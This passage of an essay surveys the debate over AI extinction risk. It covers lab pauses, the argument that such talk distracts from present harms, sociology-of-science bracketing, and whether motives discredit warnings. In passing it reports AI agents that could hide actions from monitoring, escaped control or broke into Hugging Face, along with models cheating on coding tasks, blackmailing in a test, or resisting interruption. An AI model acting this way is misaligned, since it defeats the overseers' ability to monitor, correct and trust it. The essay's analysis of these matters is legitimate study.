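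Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first read Amodei as offering to slow to 50 km/h, but now thinks the offer is closer to 85. He calculates that if humans lose control of AI after six more generations of models, a 14-day wait for each generation gives humanity 84 extra days. He wants Anthropic to stop regardless of what its rivals do.

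People who agree about the danger disagree about whether a laboratory should stop alone. The writer Scott Alexander opposes what he calls SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". As Zvi summarises him in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander supports a global pause but expects it to fail, and if it does, he wants companies that care about safety to still be at the frontier. Zvi replies that people helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop. This is the founders' argument in reverse, since the dispute is now over whether a careful laboratory reduces the risk more by staying or by leaving.

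In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that one company stop its capabilities work, move the staff to safety and products, and resume if no competitor follows. Its competitors would gain a limited lead, and everyone would learn whether they had meant what they said about pacing. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has tried this. It would test the legitimation argument better than anything that happened in 2026, because the company would be accepting a disadvantage against its rivals to get them to slow down too.

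### Who decides when to restart

Critics of pacing object that it confirms the laboratories as humanity's stewards. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic and that he would revise them if they hindered the company. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors have power because the government sends them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators who depend on a laboratory's goodwill, and who could earn several times as much by joining it, remind him more of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books.

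Defenders can point to actions that would be surprising if the warnings were only marketing. Anthropic gave up six weeks in a tight race and is moving more than 100 people, including senior leaders, away from building models. Its evaluators may publish without its editorial control, and it may remove sensitive information but not findings that are merely unflattering. A company that only wanted to look safe would be unlikely to invite outsiders to publish embarrassing findings, and some already have. On 22 October, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring.

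These sacrifices are good evidence against the marketing argument. They weaken the legitimation argument less, since a company that makes sacrifices is a more convincing steward. Some of the sacrifices are also smaller than the companies promised. Zvi writes that the labs are not giving evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect their intellectual property.

The best evidence for the legitimation argument is that every company that paused in 2026 kept the decision about when to resume. OpenAI decided for itself to resume training on 1 October. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood said they had not verified its fixes for the weaknesses they had found. Amodei writes that if Anthropic came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop", which again leaves the decision to Anthropic. By the stricter standard, the pauses of 2026 placed some burden on the companies but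 gave outsiders no control.

Amodei now says he wants to change that. In his November essay, he asks Congress to make evaluators compulsory and to let the government block both the training and the release of dangerous models. He wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply. These proposals answer much of what Karpf wrote in September. But Anthropic had earlier shared a draft bill with Congress that, by Calvin's account, would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it extremely hard for the government to block a model. If Anthropic's lobbyists now press for the version in the essay, the company will be asking to give up the control that critics say its warnings protect.

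## Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

OpenAI and Anthropic halted work in 2026 mainly because their models had escaped control or might do so. None of the halts that year was about biased hiring software, and none helped the job applicants it had turned down. Critics who argue that talk of extinction distracts from present harms have this kind of imbalance in mind.

In June 2023, *Nature*'s editors asked people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* (2024) discusses. The complaint predates ChatGPT's success. A humanities scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the stories told by Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark are very easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make them the greatest risk.

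The argument is that talk of extinction leaves some present harms with less public concern, news coverage, research money or legislative time than they would otherwise get. Evidence about one of these resources is weak evidence about the others. A voter can start worrying about extinction without worrying any less about deepfakes, but a committee with time for only one hearing has to choose between the two topics. Talk of extinction could also increase attention to present harms, if a frightening story about AI makes people more attentive to everything AI does.

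### "Wishful worries"

The historian David Brock gave critics of extinction talk the phrase "wishful worries" in a 2019 essay on the people who moderate content for internet companies. He used it for problems that it would be nice to have, and contrasted them with the "actual agonies" of the present. The fear that a machine will become too clever flatters its maker, because the machine would have to work extraordinarily well.

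Belsunces Gonçalves applies the phrase to existential risk, arguing that imagined threats overshadow urgent ones such as bias, environmental damage and lost jobs, and let technology leaders pose as ethical guardians. In their review of 81 papers, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil use it mainly to say that the risk is implausible. These claims are separate, because whether a risk is plausible does not settle whether it takes policymakers' attention away from other problems. Writers who use the phrase can easily assert both claims while giving evidence for only one.

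The idea that ethical attention can run out also predates the AI debate. *Technology hypes*, by Bareis, Roßmann and Bordignon, cites Alfred Nordmann's 2007 warning about nanotechnology, that "tunnel visions" use up "ethical resources" needed for more pressing matters. It also cites the reply that public debate about imagined futures lets people shape a technology early, which may justify using those resources.

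*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) describes the treatment of "emotion AI" in the EU's AI Act. This software is meant to read people's feelings from their faces or voices, though critics doubt that it can. By the paper's account, early drafts of the Act addressed mass emotional manipulation, a wishful worry, until campaigners drew attention to the harm that unreliable systems do. The final law bans most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. This suggests that lawmakers can focus on an imagined harm and that determined campaigners can change that focus, though the example does not concern extinction.

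### What headlines did to 10,800 people

The best evidence on public concern comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online survey experiments run between February and June 2024. The experiments had 3,000, 3,000 and 4,800 participants, all in the United States except for 1,500 in Britain in the second study.

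Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that writing style would not differ between groups. Participants in three treatment groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits, while a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

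The table shows the average effect of reading the extinction headlines, compared with reading nothing. An adjusted P-value below 0.05 is usually taken to mean that an effect is unlikely to be chance. The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will look significant by luck.

| What participants rated | Study and scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
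|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
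| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of catastrophe, and nearly all the effects on immediate harms are positive or close to zero. The only sign of distraction in the main results is a drop of 0.42 points in Study 2, which just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in the larger Study 3. Judging from the unadjusted P-values, Study 3's results are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.2 points on either ten-point measure of immediate harms. This is more informative than "no significant effect", which a study could find simply because it was too small.

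Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. But in Study 3 they rated the two kinds of risk as having about the same impact if they occurred, which is odd given that existential risks include human extinction. Perhaps people don't take such a question literally. The impact ratings look like a rough measure, and the only hint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms depends on them.

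A more serious limitation is that the ratings did not make participants choose between dangers. A participant could give every danger a nine, whereas the distraction argument is about limited resources. The first two studies also asked people to rank outcomes and invited them to sign a petition for responsible AI development. Those measures are closer to a real choice, but the article uses the ratings to test the distraction hypothesis.

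In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that the discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" happening at the expense of present problems. A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, cites the experiments and goes further, saying that the distraction claim "simply is not true". A test of five headlines cannot establish that.

Some campaigners have the opposite complaint, that extinction hardly holds the public's attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and struggle to picture exponential growth. They tested messages on 1,063 respondents and report that those about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health raise concern more. They work for campaign and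 policy organisations, so they have a professional interest in finding messages that work, but their result fits the ratings in Hoes and Gilardi's studies. If the public soon forgets warnings about extinction, those warnings are unlikely to crowd out much concern about present harms.

The experiments don't show how talk of extinction affects parliaments and funders. Voters may still care most about bias while a minister spends the year on superintelligence, because the minister listens to different people. Five headlines also can't reproduce the effect of years of repetition or of a lobbyist who visits every month. The experiments took place two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so readers had no such incident to connect with the warnings.

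### The argument, premise by premise

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the institutional version from editorials, blog posts and interviews. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Their reconstruction has two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk (a) increases hype and investment in AI, (b) lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, (c) leads AI companies to frame public debate around future risks, and (d) leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
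2. If such talk has these effects, it distracts from the harm that AI causes today.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so Swoboda and colleagues challenge the premises. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Funding for generative AI did grow almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. But they think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation, since it could have caused both the investment and the alarm. They add that more money could pay for work on both present and future problems.

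On the second effect, they agree that executives are prominent but point out that executives were powerful in policy debates long before anyone warned of extinction from AI. They add that tobacco and energy companies used their power to play down risks. They concede that lobbying for self-regulation could distract from present harms, and deny only that talk of extinction causes it.

They find little evidence for the third effect. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in February 2024, the company took the feature offline. Its chief executive called the pictures "unacceptable" and did not change the subject to superintelligence. OpenAI's whistleblowers complained of agreements that stopped employees from reporting risks to regulators, which looks more like an attempt to suppress all talk of danger. These are only two anecdotes, and a company can apologise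 for a bad product one week and talk about the far future the next.

They cite California as evidence against the fourth effect, because its governor signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. But the distraction argument also concerns the time and effort spent on bills, whether or not they become law. Legislators, their staff and dozens of lobby groups spent much of that year on the vetoed bill, and nobody has established what they would have worked on without it.

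Swoboda and colleagues reject the second premise because attention is not always zero-sum. They allow that there may be "some" distraction, for instance if people with one view of AI risk favour removing bias from training data and people with another view consider that ineffective. Overall, they conclude that the argument is "largely unsupported". That seems right about the argument they reconstructed, in which distraction always results from companies and politicians behaving in particular ways. But disproving all four effects would not refute the simplest version, which is that an institution has a fixed number of hours and now spends some of them on extinction.

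### Before and after the spring of 2023

Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on a comparison by Grunewald, an AI governance researcher, as evidence that attention to existential risk has not reduced attention to other harms. Grunewald, who said he was closer to the people who worry about extinction, posted the comparison on an internet forum in late 2023. He compared several indicators from before and after the spring of 2023, when the pause letter and the extinction statement appeared.

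On policy, Grunewald pointed to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more extreme dangers. The Bletchley Park summit seemed to give present harms less attention, since three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects close to existential risk. He counted this as some evidence of crowding out, but argued that an international meeting naturally takes up global dangers.

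He also examined Google searches from January 2022 onwards, using a statistical model to try to separate interest in existential risk from interest in AI generally. A rise of one standard deviation in searches for existential risk went with a fall of 0.3 in searches for copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Most of the other effects were indistinguishable from zero. He names copyright as the only present harm that may have lost attention, but his table also shows a fall of 0.1 in searches for "AI ethics", with a margin of error that just excludes zero. That effect is tiny, and the model is crude. It also implies, implausibly, that interest in existential risk reduces interest in Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher.

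He also looked at Twitter followers and grants. Prominent critics of present harms gained followers at least as quickly as before. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, up from a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. Grants take months to arrange, so work on some of this funding may have begun before the warnings made headlines.

Grunewald called each strand weak on its own. They also share a weakness, because ChatGPT was drawing people and money to every subject connected with AI, so attention to present harms could have grown even if talk of extinction held it back. Suppose two similar committees each spent 10 hours on present harms in 2022. In 2023, one took up extinction and spent 14 hours on present harms, while the other ignored extinction and spent 18. The first committee spent four more hours on present harms than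 it had the year before, but four fewer than the second committee. Testing for crowding out requires a comparison like the second one, which Grunewald didn't have.

### Later records

Evidence since then supports both sides. Grunewald and Swoboda et al. both relied on Biden's executive order, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office in January 2025. His administration revoked it because it saw the order as a burden on industry, so the loss of the order's protections against bias can hardly be blamed on talk of extinction.

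Of the nine "Insight Forums" on AI that the US Senate majority leader held in autumn 2023, one was about doomsday scenarios, while others covered work, elections, privacy and copyright. The forums were the Senate's main effort on AI that year, so they give a rough measure of how legislators spent their time. In Britain, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, although it did not rule out catastrophe, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The article itself argues that both sides of the debate overlook people in poorer countries, such as Kenyans who have already lived through online misinformation campaigns.

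Britain also offers the strongest support for the claim that talk of extinction crowds out present harms. When the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. An institution that owed much to fears about advanced AI had publicly set aside a present harm. But in the same announcement, the government created a team to work on criminal misuse, such as fraud and AI-made images of child abuse, which are also present harms. The government may simply have preferred security to fairness, or wanted to please the new administration in Washington.

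California's governor signed a law on catastrophic risks from AI and, two weeks later, a law on companion chatbots that includes rules for users who express suicidal thoughts. A legislature can evidently pass both kinds of law in one session.

In October 2025, ten American foundations pledged $500 million over five years to Humanity AI, a programme covering subjects such as democracy, education and work. The pledge doesn't show what they would have given otherwise. *Handling the hype* (Züger, Kuper and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with people who build technology for the public interest, who expected excitement about AI in general to improve their own funding. This supports the idea that attention spreads from one AI subject to another, but it doesn't show that fear of extinction has this effect.

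News coverage is the least examined part of the argument. Hoes and Gilardi cite a 2023 analysis of British headlines in which alarming coverage of AI often matched existential themes. The analysis doesn't show whether newspapers dropped stories about present harms as a result.

### Accountability first

AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that monitors automated decisions, says in its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) that it takes long-term risks seriously but wants governments to start with people's rights and the systems companies already sell. This position does not depend on proof that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, because a person denied a job by a biased program has a claim to a remedy however much attention other dangers receive.

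Loi and colleagues mainly criticise a calculation made by some longtermists, who hold that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. These longtermists multiply the chance of preventing extinction by the number of people who might ever live. A grant with a one-in-a-million chance of saving a future population of a trillion then has an expected value of a million lives, so it outranks a programme certain to save 100,000 people now. Loi and colleagues object that the probability is somebody's opinion and that rights don't belong in such a sum. They conclude that the two approaches will remain in conflict because one of them is "designed to override the other".

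This is a good objection to that calculation, but many people who fear AI don't need the calculation. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that everyone will die within 20 years can appeal to the right to life of people already born. Loi and colleagues also give a reason for cooperation, though they don't seem to notice it. They describe a chain in which human rights violations weaken democracy, weak democracies fail to coordinate, and nobody can then deal with an existential threat. A longtermist who accepted that chain would want to fund accountability too.

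The paper's argument about rights does not require its further claim that talk of future disasters "redirects attention and resources" from present harm. The main figure it cites for this claim is the $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, has directed to AI safety research. The sum shows how much the funder cares about the subject, but the money may not have been diverted from work on accountability. Open Philanthropy also funds work on malaria and farm animal welfare, so if AI safety took money from other causes, it may well have been from those. Some safety research, such as training on human judgements, also addresses present harms.

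### What would settle the institutional version

Testing this for legislators would mean sorting every hearing, bill and staff post on AI by subject, from well before 2023 until now, and comparing committees that took up extinction with similar ones that did not. Diaries and agendas would be more informative than laws, because they also record meetings that produced no legislation. The strongest evidence would be draft agendas showing that a chair removed a session on bias to make room for one on loss of control. The same test would work for the AI Security Institute, where staff lists would show whether bias researchers moved to other subjects, left, or were never numerous.

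Money for extinction research may have been new, or funders may have moved it from other work. Total spending can't show which, but individual donors' records can, especially if they include rejected applications and the reasons for rejection. If foundations that began funding extinction research cut their grants for work on present harms, while similar foundations did not, that would be the first solid institutional evidence for the crowding-out argument. Researchers could start with the public tax returns in which American private foundations must list their grants.

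## Whether studying the talk leaves out whether the risk is real

How much time a committee should spend on human extinction from AI depends on how serious the danger is. Scholars who study AI talk can trace how extinction got onto the agenda, but most decline to say how likely it is. People who fear AI object that this leaves out the question that matters most. The scholars' reasons for leaving it out are much older than the AI debate.

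### Why sociologists bracket truth

Until the 1970s, sociologists who studied scientific beliefs mostly explained the mistaken ones. To explain why people in the early nineteenth century believed in phrenology, the doctrine that the shape of the skull reveals character, they looked for social causes such as ambition or class. To explain why chemists believed in oxygen, they thought it enough to say that the evidence supported it. David Bloor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objected to this in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976). He set out four rules for what he called the strong programme:

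- Causality: find out what brings a belief about.
- Impartiality: explain true beliefs as well as false ones.
- Symmetry: use the same kinds of cause for both.
- Reflexivity: apply the same method to sociology itself.

Steven Shapin, a historian who worked with Bloor, studied the phrenology dispute in Edinburgh this way. He found that phrenology appealed to people outside the city's elite, while its main opponents were professors and gentlemen inside it. A historian who explained only the believers' views would have missed that the opponents, who were right about phrenology, also had a social position to defend.

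In Briatte's *Interview with David Bloor* (2007), Bloor says symmetry asks only for "equal curiosity" about true and false beliefs, and he points out that this presupposes a difference between them. He rejects the reading, common among critics, that symmetry makes all beliefs equally good. He also calls it "completely indefensible" to read the strong programme as denying that evidence influences scientists. What a chemist sees in the laboratory can be one cause of what she believes, but it is rarely the whole explanation, because other chemists often see the same thing and conclude something else.

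Harry Collins, another sociologist of science, went further. By Bloor's account, Collins recommends treating science as if it were seeing pictures in a fire, where the flames contribute little to what people see. Bloor disagrees, though he accepts that Collins means this as a method and not as a theory of the world.

This disagreement affects how scholars explain fear of AI. Suppose an engineer comes to fear AI after watching a model deceive its testers. Bloor's method would count what she saw among the causes of her fear, along with her friends, her employer and the books she has read. Collins's method would leave out what she saw. Studies of AI imaginaries mostly work in Collins's way, usually without saying so, because they analyse essays and manifestos and hardly mention how actual models behave. A reader can easily conclude that the fear rests only on stories and interests, when the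 scholars didn't look for other causes.

Bracketing still has advantages. It lets scholars start work before the experts agree, which could take decades. It also protects them from hindsight, since the winning side of a dispute looks more reasonable afterwards. And some findings hold whoever turns out to be right. For example, a scholar could trace the AGI clause through Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI without knowing whether AGI is possible.

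Sociologists can also study reliability. *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"* proposes that they explain why science differs from other ways of forming beliefs, on the grounds that scientific rationality must have some basis in institutions. In the case of AI, they would ask whether the organisation behind a warning has ways of catching its own mistakes, such as letting outsiders repeat its tests. The answer would help a minister more than another account of who benefits from the warning.

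### Latour's doubt

Bruno Latour did as much as anyone to show how much social work goes into establishing a scientific fact. In his study of Louis Pasteur, he argued that French society accepted Pasteur's discoveries largely for social reasons that earlier historians had neglected. Latour (2004) later asked, in *Why Has Critique Run out of Steam?*, whether scholars had a duty to "add fresh ruins" to a world already full of wars.

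Latour was troubled partly by a memo in which Frank Luntz, a Republican strategist, advised his party to keep stressing scientific uncertainty about global warming. Latour himself had spent years stressing the uncertainty of science, for quite different reasons. *The philosophy of Bruno Latour part II* (2011) quotes him asking of science studies, "Was I wrong to participate in the invention of this field"? Sassower (2022), in *Why Does Latour the Postmodern Critic Still Matter?*, reads Latour's essay as the self-criticism that sociologists of science expect of one another. Bloor's fourth rule also requires this self-criticism.

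Latour wanted scholars to keep criticising, but to do it by moving closer to the facts and studying everything that supports them, including the people who care about them. In his abstract, he says that critique becomes empty if doubting facts can only mean moving away from proof.

In October 2025 David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, objected to state AI laws and accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Critics of the industry make a similar accusation because they want stronger rules. Sacks may not have learned it from them, but a scholar who shows that warnings serve the interests of the people who make them can't control who uses the finding.

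How far Latour's worry applies to AI depends on how good the warnings are. By 2004, when his essay came out, climate scientists had temperature records, ice cores and broad agreement that people were warming the planet. Nobody has comparable evidence for extinction by AI. But criticizing a warning too little can also be a mistake, as it was in 2003, when the American and British governments invaded Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist. Scholars who bracket the question of whether the AI risk is real can't determine which of these cases it resembles.

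### Real, constructed or both

Sociologists had a similar dispute about pollution and nuclear power. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky asked why Americans had become so worried about the environment. They argued that people choose which dangers to fear partly according to the kind of group they belong to, and that environmental groups favoured hidden, catastrophic dangers because these helped hold their members together. Many readers took this as dismissing environmentalists. Douglas later insisted that the dangers were all too real and that she was explaining how societies assign blame for them.

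The German sociologist Ulrich Beck held that risks are both real and constructed. His *Risk Society* came out in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl accident. People can't see or smell radiation, so they depend on instruments, experts and officials to learn about it. Radiation damages cells whatever anyone believes, but the legal limit on exposure depends on how many extra cancers a committee is willing to accept.

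AI risk seems to be partly a matter of fact and partly a product of human choices, but that answer is only useful if one says which part is which. Whether a model will resist being shut down is a fact about the model. People decided that $500 million of damage should count as a critical harm in California's vetoed bill, and that a statement on extinction should compare AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Researchers can check estimates of radiation risk against actual cancers, but there are no past extinctions by AI to count, so estimates of that risk depend more on which analogy or risk model someone chooses.

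AI also differs from a danger such as an asteroid in that what people say about it can change the risk. The risk from AI depends on what companies build and how much they hurry. If talk of a race makes them hurry, anyone estimating the risk needs to take that talk into account. This is probably the best reason for people who fear AI to read the sociologists.

### Who brackets and who judges

Oldenburg and Papyshev compare three manifestos without saying which camp is right about the technology, which is a clear case of bracketing. Their findings would hold whichever camp turned out to be right.

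Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, openly judges the risk implausible and explains why, so readers can weigh each of his reasons separately. In 2025 he called AGI a myth that rests on three mistakes: believing that a machine's intelligence can be fully general, crediting machines with desires and an urge to survive, and assuming that a clever enough machine could overpower the physical world. His point about desires is the weakest, because the usual argument for the risk doesn't depend on them. A system trained to finish a task may resist interruption because it can't finish if someone switches it off. His point about power is stronger, since even a very intelligent machine needs electricity, chips and some way of acting on the world.

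*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers, calls extinction by a rogue superintelligence "extremely unlikely" but "not an impossibility". It argues that species have driven others extinct by competing for resources, hunting them or changing their environment, and that today's AI does none of these to people. It also argues that AI depends on people for power, chips and repairs, so a superintelligence would have reason to keep them alive.

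They add that intelligence does not decide such cases. In the late Devonian, the spread of plants probably helped cause a mass extinction that killed many cleverer species. But this shows only that a species can do great damage without being intelligent, not that intelligence is harmless. The argument from dependence is better, though it holds only while the dependence lasts, and a superintelligence could wait for it to end.

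The most useful part of the essay by Richards and colleagues is a set of checkpoints that would show the danger becoming more pressing. These include a fully automated economy, from mines to chip factories, and autonomous control over weapons of mass destruction. Few writers on either side tell readers what would change their assessment of the risk.

Bareis and colleagues are harder to classify. In their methods section, they write that futures in which AI escapes control "can neither be proven or disproven" and that one can only judge how plausible they are. Yet they go from finding weak arguments in 81 papers to calling the risk itself a wishful worry. This is only a partial change of position, because they never claimed to be neutral about plausibility.

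### Testing "not technically feasible"

Belsunces Gonçalves shifts his position further, in a paper mainly about how undefined promises attract investment. In his introduction he says that the technical feasibility of AGI is the subject of "a strong controversy", but in his discussion he writes that AGI works as a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible". He reports no finding in between that settles the controversy, and in his conclusion he again describes the matter as one of "serious controversies".

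The works he cites don't settle it either. He cites five publications for the view that current methods are unsuited to AGI or incapable of reaching it. Even if all five are right, another method might work. He also cites Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who argued in 2023 that language models already are a form of AGI. And he says AGI has no agreed definition, which makes it very hard to prove that nobody can build it. One would first have to choose a definition, and some are far easier to meet than others.

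A charitable reader might take "not technically feasible" to mean "not feasible yet". That would fit his frequent description of AGI as a "not-yet-existing" technology and his comparison of it with nuclear fusion, which physicists have produced in laboratories but nobody has used in a commercial power station. On this reading he is right, and most of his theory of investment still holds, because a promise can attract investors whether or not anyone eventually keeps it.

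However, the weaker reading doesn't support his use of "wishful worries" for existential risk. If engineers might build AGI in ten years, a government could reasonably start worrying now. That part of his argument depends on the stronger claim, which he hasn't shown.

Agüera y Arcas believes that AGI is already here, yet he is among the writers who consider extinction by AI extremely unlikely. Proving that AGI is feasible would not prove that it is dangerous, and critics who focus on feasibility may be disputing the wrong step in the argument.

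### What a motive can show

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They answer the marketing argument on a page of the book's online supplement, *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, where they write that questions about executives' motives "don't bear on the facts about how smart machines would behave". Whether people profit from talking about a danger doesn't determine whether it is real.

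Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he got the idea for the ring structure of benzene from a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. A daydream is a poor source, but other chemists could test the structure, and the ring turned out to be real. In the same way, a reader can check an argument that AI will pursue unintended goals without knowing who is paying its author.

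Most people can't check everything, though. When the head of a laboratory says that his unreleased models alarm him, listeners have to decide how far to trust him, and his motives are relevant to that. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that we can learn "a little" from such motives about whether to trust executives. They rely on the same point when they list a Nobel laureate, whistleblowers, the late Pope and a former head of the Federal Trade Commission as people who are worried without having a corporate incentive, since that matters only if incentives affect credibility. A pope's motives are no better evidence about machines than a chief executive's.

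Some of their evidence is useful against the marketing argument. They say they warned Sam Altman and Elon Musk, before the two founded OpenAI, that the plan seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They also contrast Altman's 2015 blog post about the threat from superhuman AI with his 2023 testimony to Congress, in which he listed privacy, disinformation and similar concerns. This looks more like playing the danger down than using it to promote AI. But he also told the senators that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", so the contrast is less sharp than they make it.

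A calculation shows how much a motive should matter. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that before hearing an executive's warning, you think there is a 10% chance that the risk is real. Call the chance that he would warn if it is real *a*, and the chance that he would warn if it is not real *b*. After hearing him, you should put the probability at

0.1*a* / (0.1*a* + 0.9*b*).

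| Who gives the warning | *a* | *b* | Probability after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| An executive who would warn either way, because it pays | 0.8 | 0.8 | 10% |
| An executive who is less likely to warn if the risk is not real | 0.8 | 0.4 | about 18% |
| Two such executives who reached their views independently | 0.8 each | 0.4 each | about 31% |
| An executive who would tend to hide a real danger | 0.4 | 0.8 | about 5% |

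If the executive would give the same warning whether or not the risk was real, his warning isn't evidence either way, and your estimate stays at 10% rather than dropping to zero. A critic who shows that a company profits from fear has given you a reason to ignore the company, but you still need some other way to judge the risk.

The last row is the only one in which a warning should reassure you. It describes a company that behaves as tobacco companies did, keeping quiet about the dangers it knows of and talking about ones it doesn't believe in. Critics who think a warning from an AI company is evidence against the danger need to show that the companies behave this way. The third row also needs care, because many of the hundreds of people who signed the 2023 statement on extinction had read the same books and worked with one another. Their signatures are therefore much weaker evidence than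 hundreds of independent opinions would be.

In a checklist for readers, Bareis and colleagues ask whether the people who wrote a paper on existential risk have a personal, financial or political interest in drawing attention to AI. This is a sensible question about testimony, but it is less useful for a published argument, which readers can examine for themselves. Under Bloor's fourth rule, the question also applies to the sceptics. Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, which would probably sell more AI if people feared the technology less. Academics who became known for criticising the industry would find it awkward to admit that its warnings were right.

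### Why the critics need an answer

Critics of talk about AI often draw conclusions that depend on the size of the risk. Calling the risk a distraction implies that it deserves less attention than it gets, which would be false if the risk were large enough. Similarly, critics can't call a claim "hype" without some idea of the truth it exaggerates.

The same law can be prudent or wasteful depending on the risk. Suppose a safety law costs $1 billion a year and would halve the chance of an AI disaster costing $100 billion. It pays for itself if that chance is more than 2% a year. At 10%, the law saves $5 billion a year on average. At 0.1%, it costs 20 times as much as it saves. The law's political history is identical in both cases, and so a study of how its supporters talked would be too. This is also true of a laboratory's decision to pause.

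Scholars who set aside whether the risk is real have a good reply: it matters either way who makes the decisions and who answers for mistakes. If the risk is real, a few unelected executives are taking chances with everyone's lives. If it isn't, they have gained influence over public policy through a false alarm. In both cases people have reason to want courts, legislators or independent inspectors to be able to overrule the companies. A critic can defend this conclusion without knowing how a superintelligence would behave.

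But the size of the risk does affect what accountability should look like. Richards and colleagues give the example of rules against publishing AI models for anyone to download. These rules make sense if the aim is to stop an autonomous AI from spreading beyond human control, but they could also make AI less transparent and help a few companies keep a monopoly. Publishing the models is a good way to hold companies to account if the danger is small, but it may be a terrible idea if the danger is large, because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. Accountability also depends on how much time a government has. With 20 years it can hold public inquiries, but with two it may have to act before most people have heard of the problem.

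### Can evidence count against the fear?

Many critics avoid judging the risk because they think claims about future AI can't be checked now, so scholars can only study the claims. The strongest version of this argument comes from supporters of AI development. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, call Yudkowsky and Soares's theory "functionally unfalsifiable". All three work at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work with AI, so they have a stake in the answer, but readers can check the argument themselves.

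Barnett and colleagues object that Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss friendly behavior by today's models as weak evidence because a model with dangerous goals might also act friendly. They write that one could say the same of a coworker who brings in homemade cookies and might be a poisoner, an idea nobody takes seriously without specific evidence. They also discuss six examples from the book's supplement, including models that cheated on coding tasks and a model that resorted to blackmail in a test. Yudkowsky and Soares present these as signs of alien motives. Barnett and colleagues reply that people cheat and blackmail too, so the examples suggest human motives if anything.

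Readers of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum raised two good objections. One was that some dangerous behavior may not appear until systems are very capable, so an argument about it has to rest partly on reasoning. The other was that a machine with ordinary human selfishness and superhuman abilities could still be a disaster. Neither objection removes the need for evidence. An argument that can't be tested until it is too late may be correct, but people can't tell it apart from a similar argument that is wrong.

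Barnett and colleagues judge future risks most plausible when they have direct precedents in existing AI systems. In November 2025 they gave flattery and gaming of tests as examples, and more serious ones appeared in 2026.

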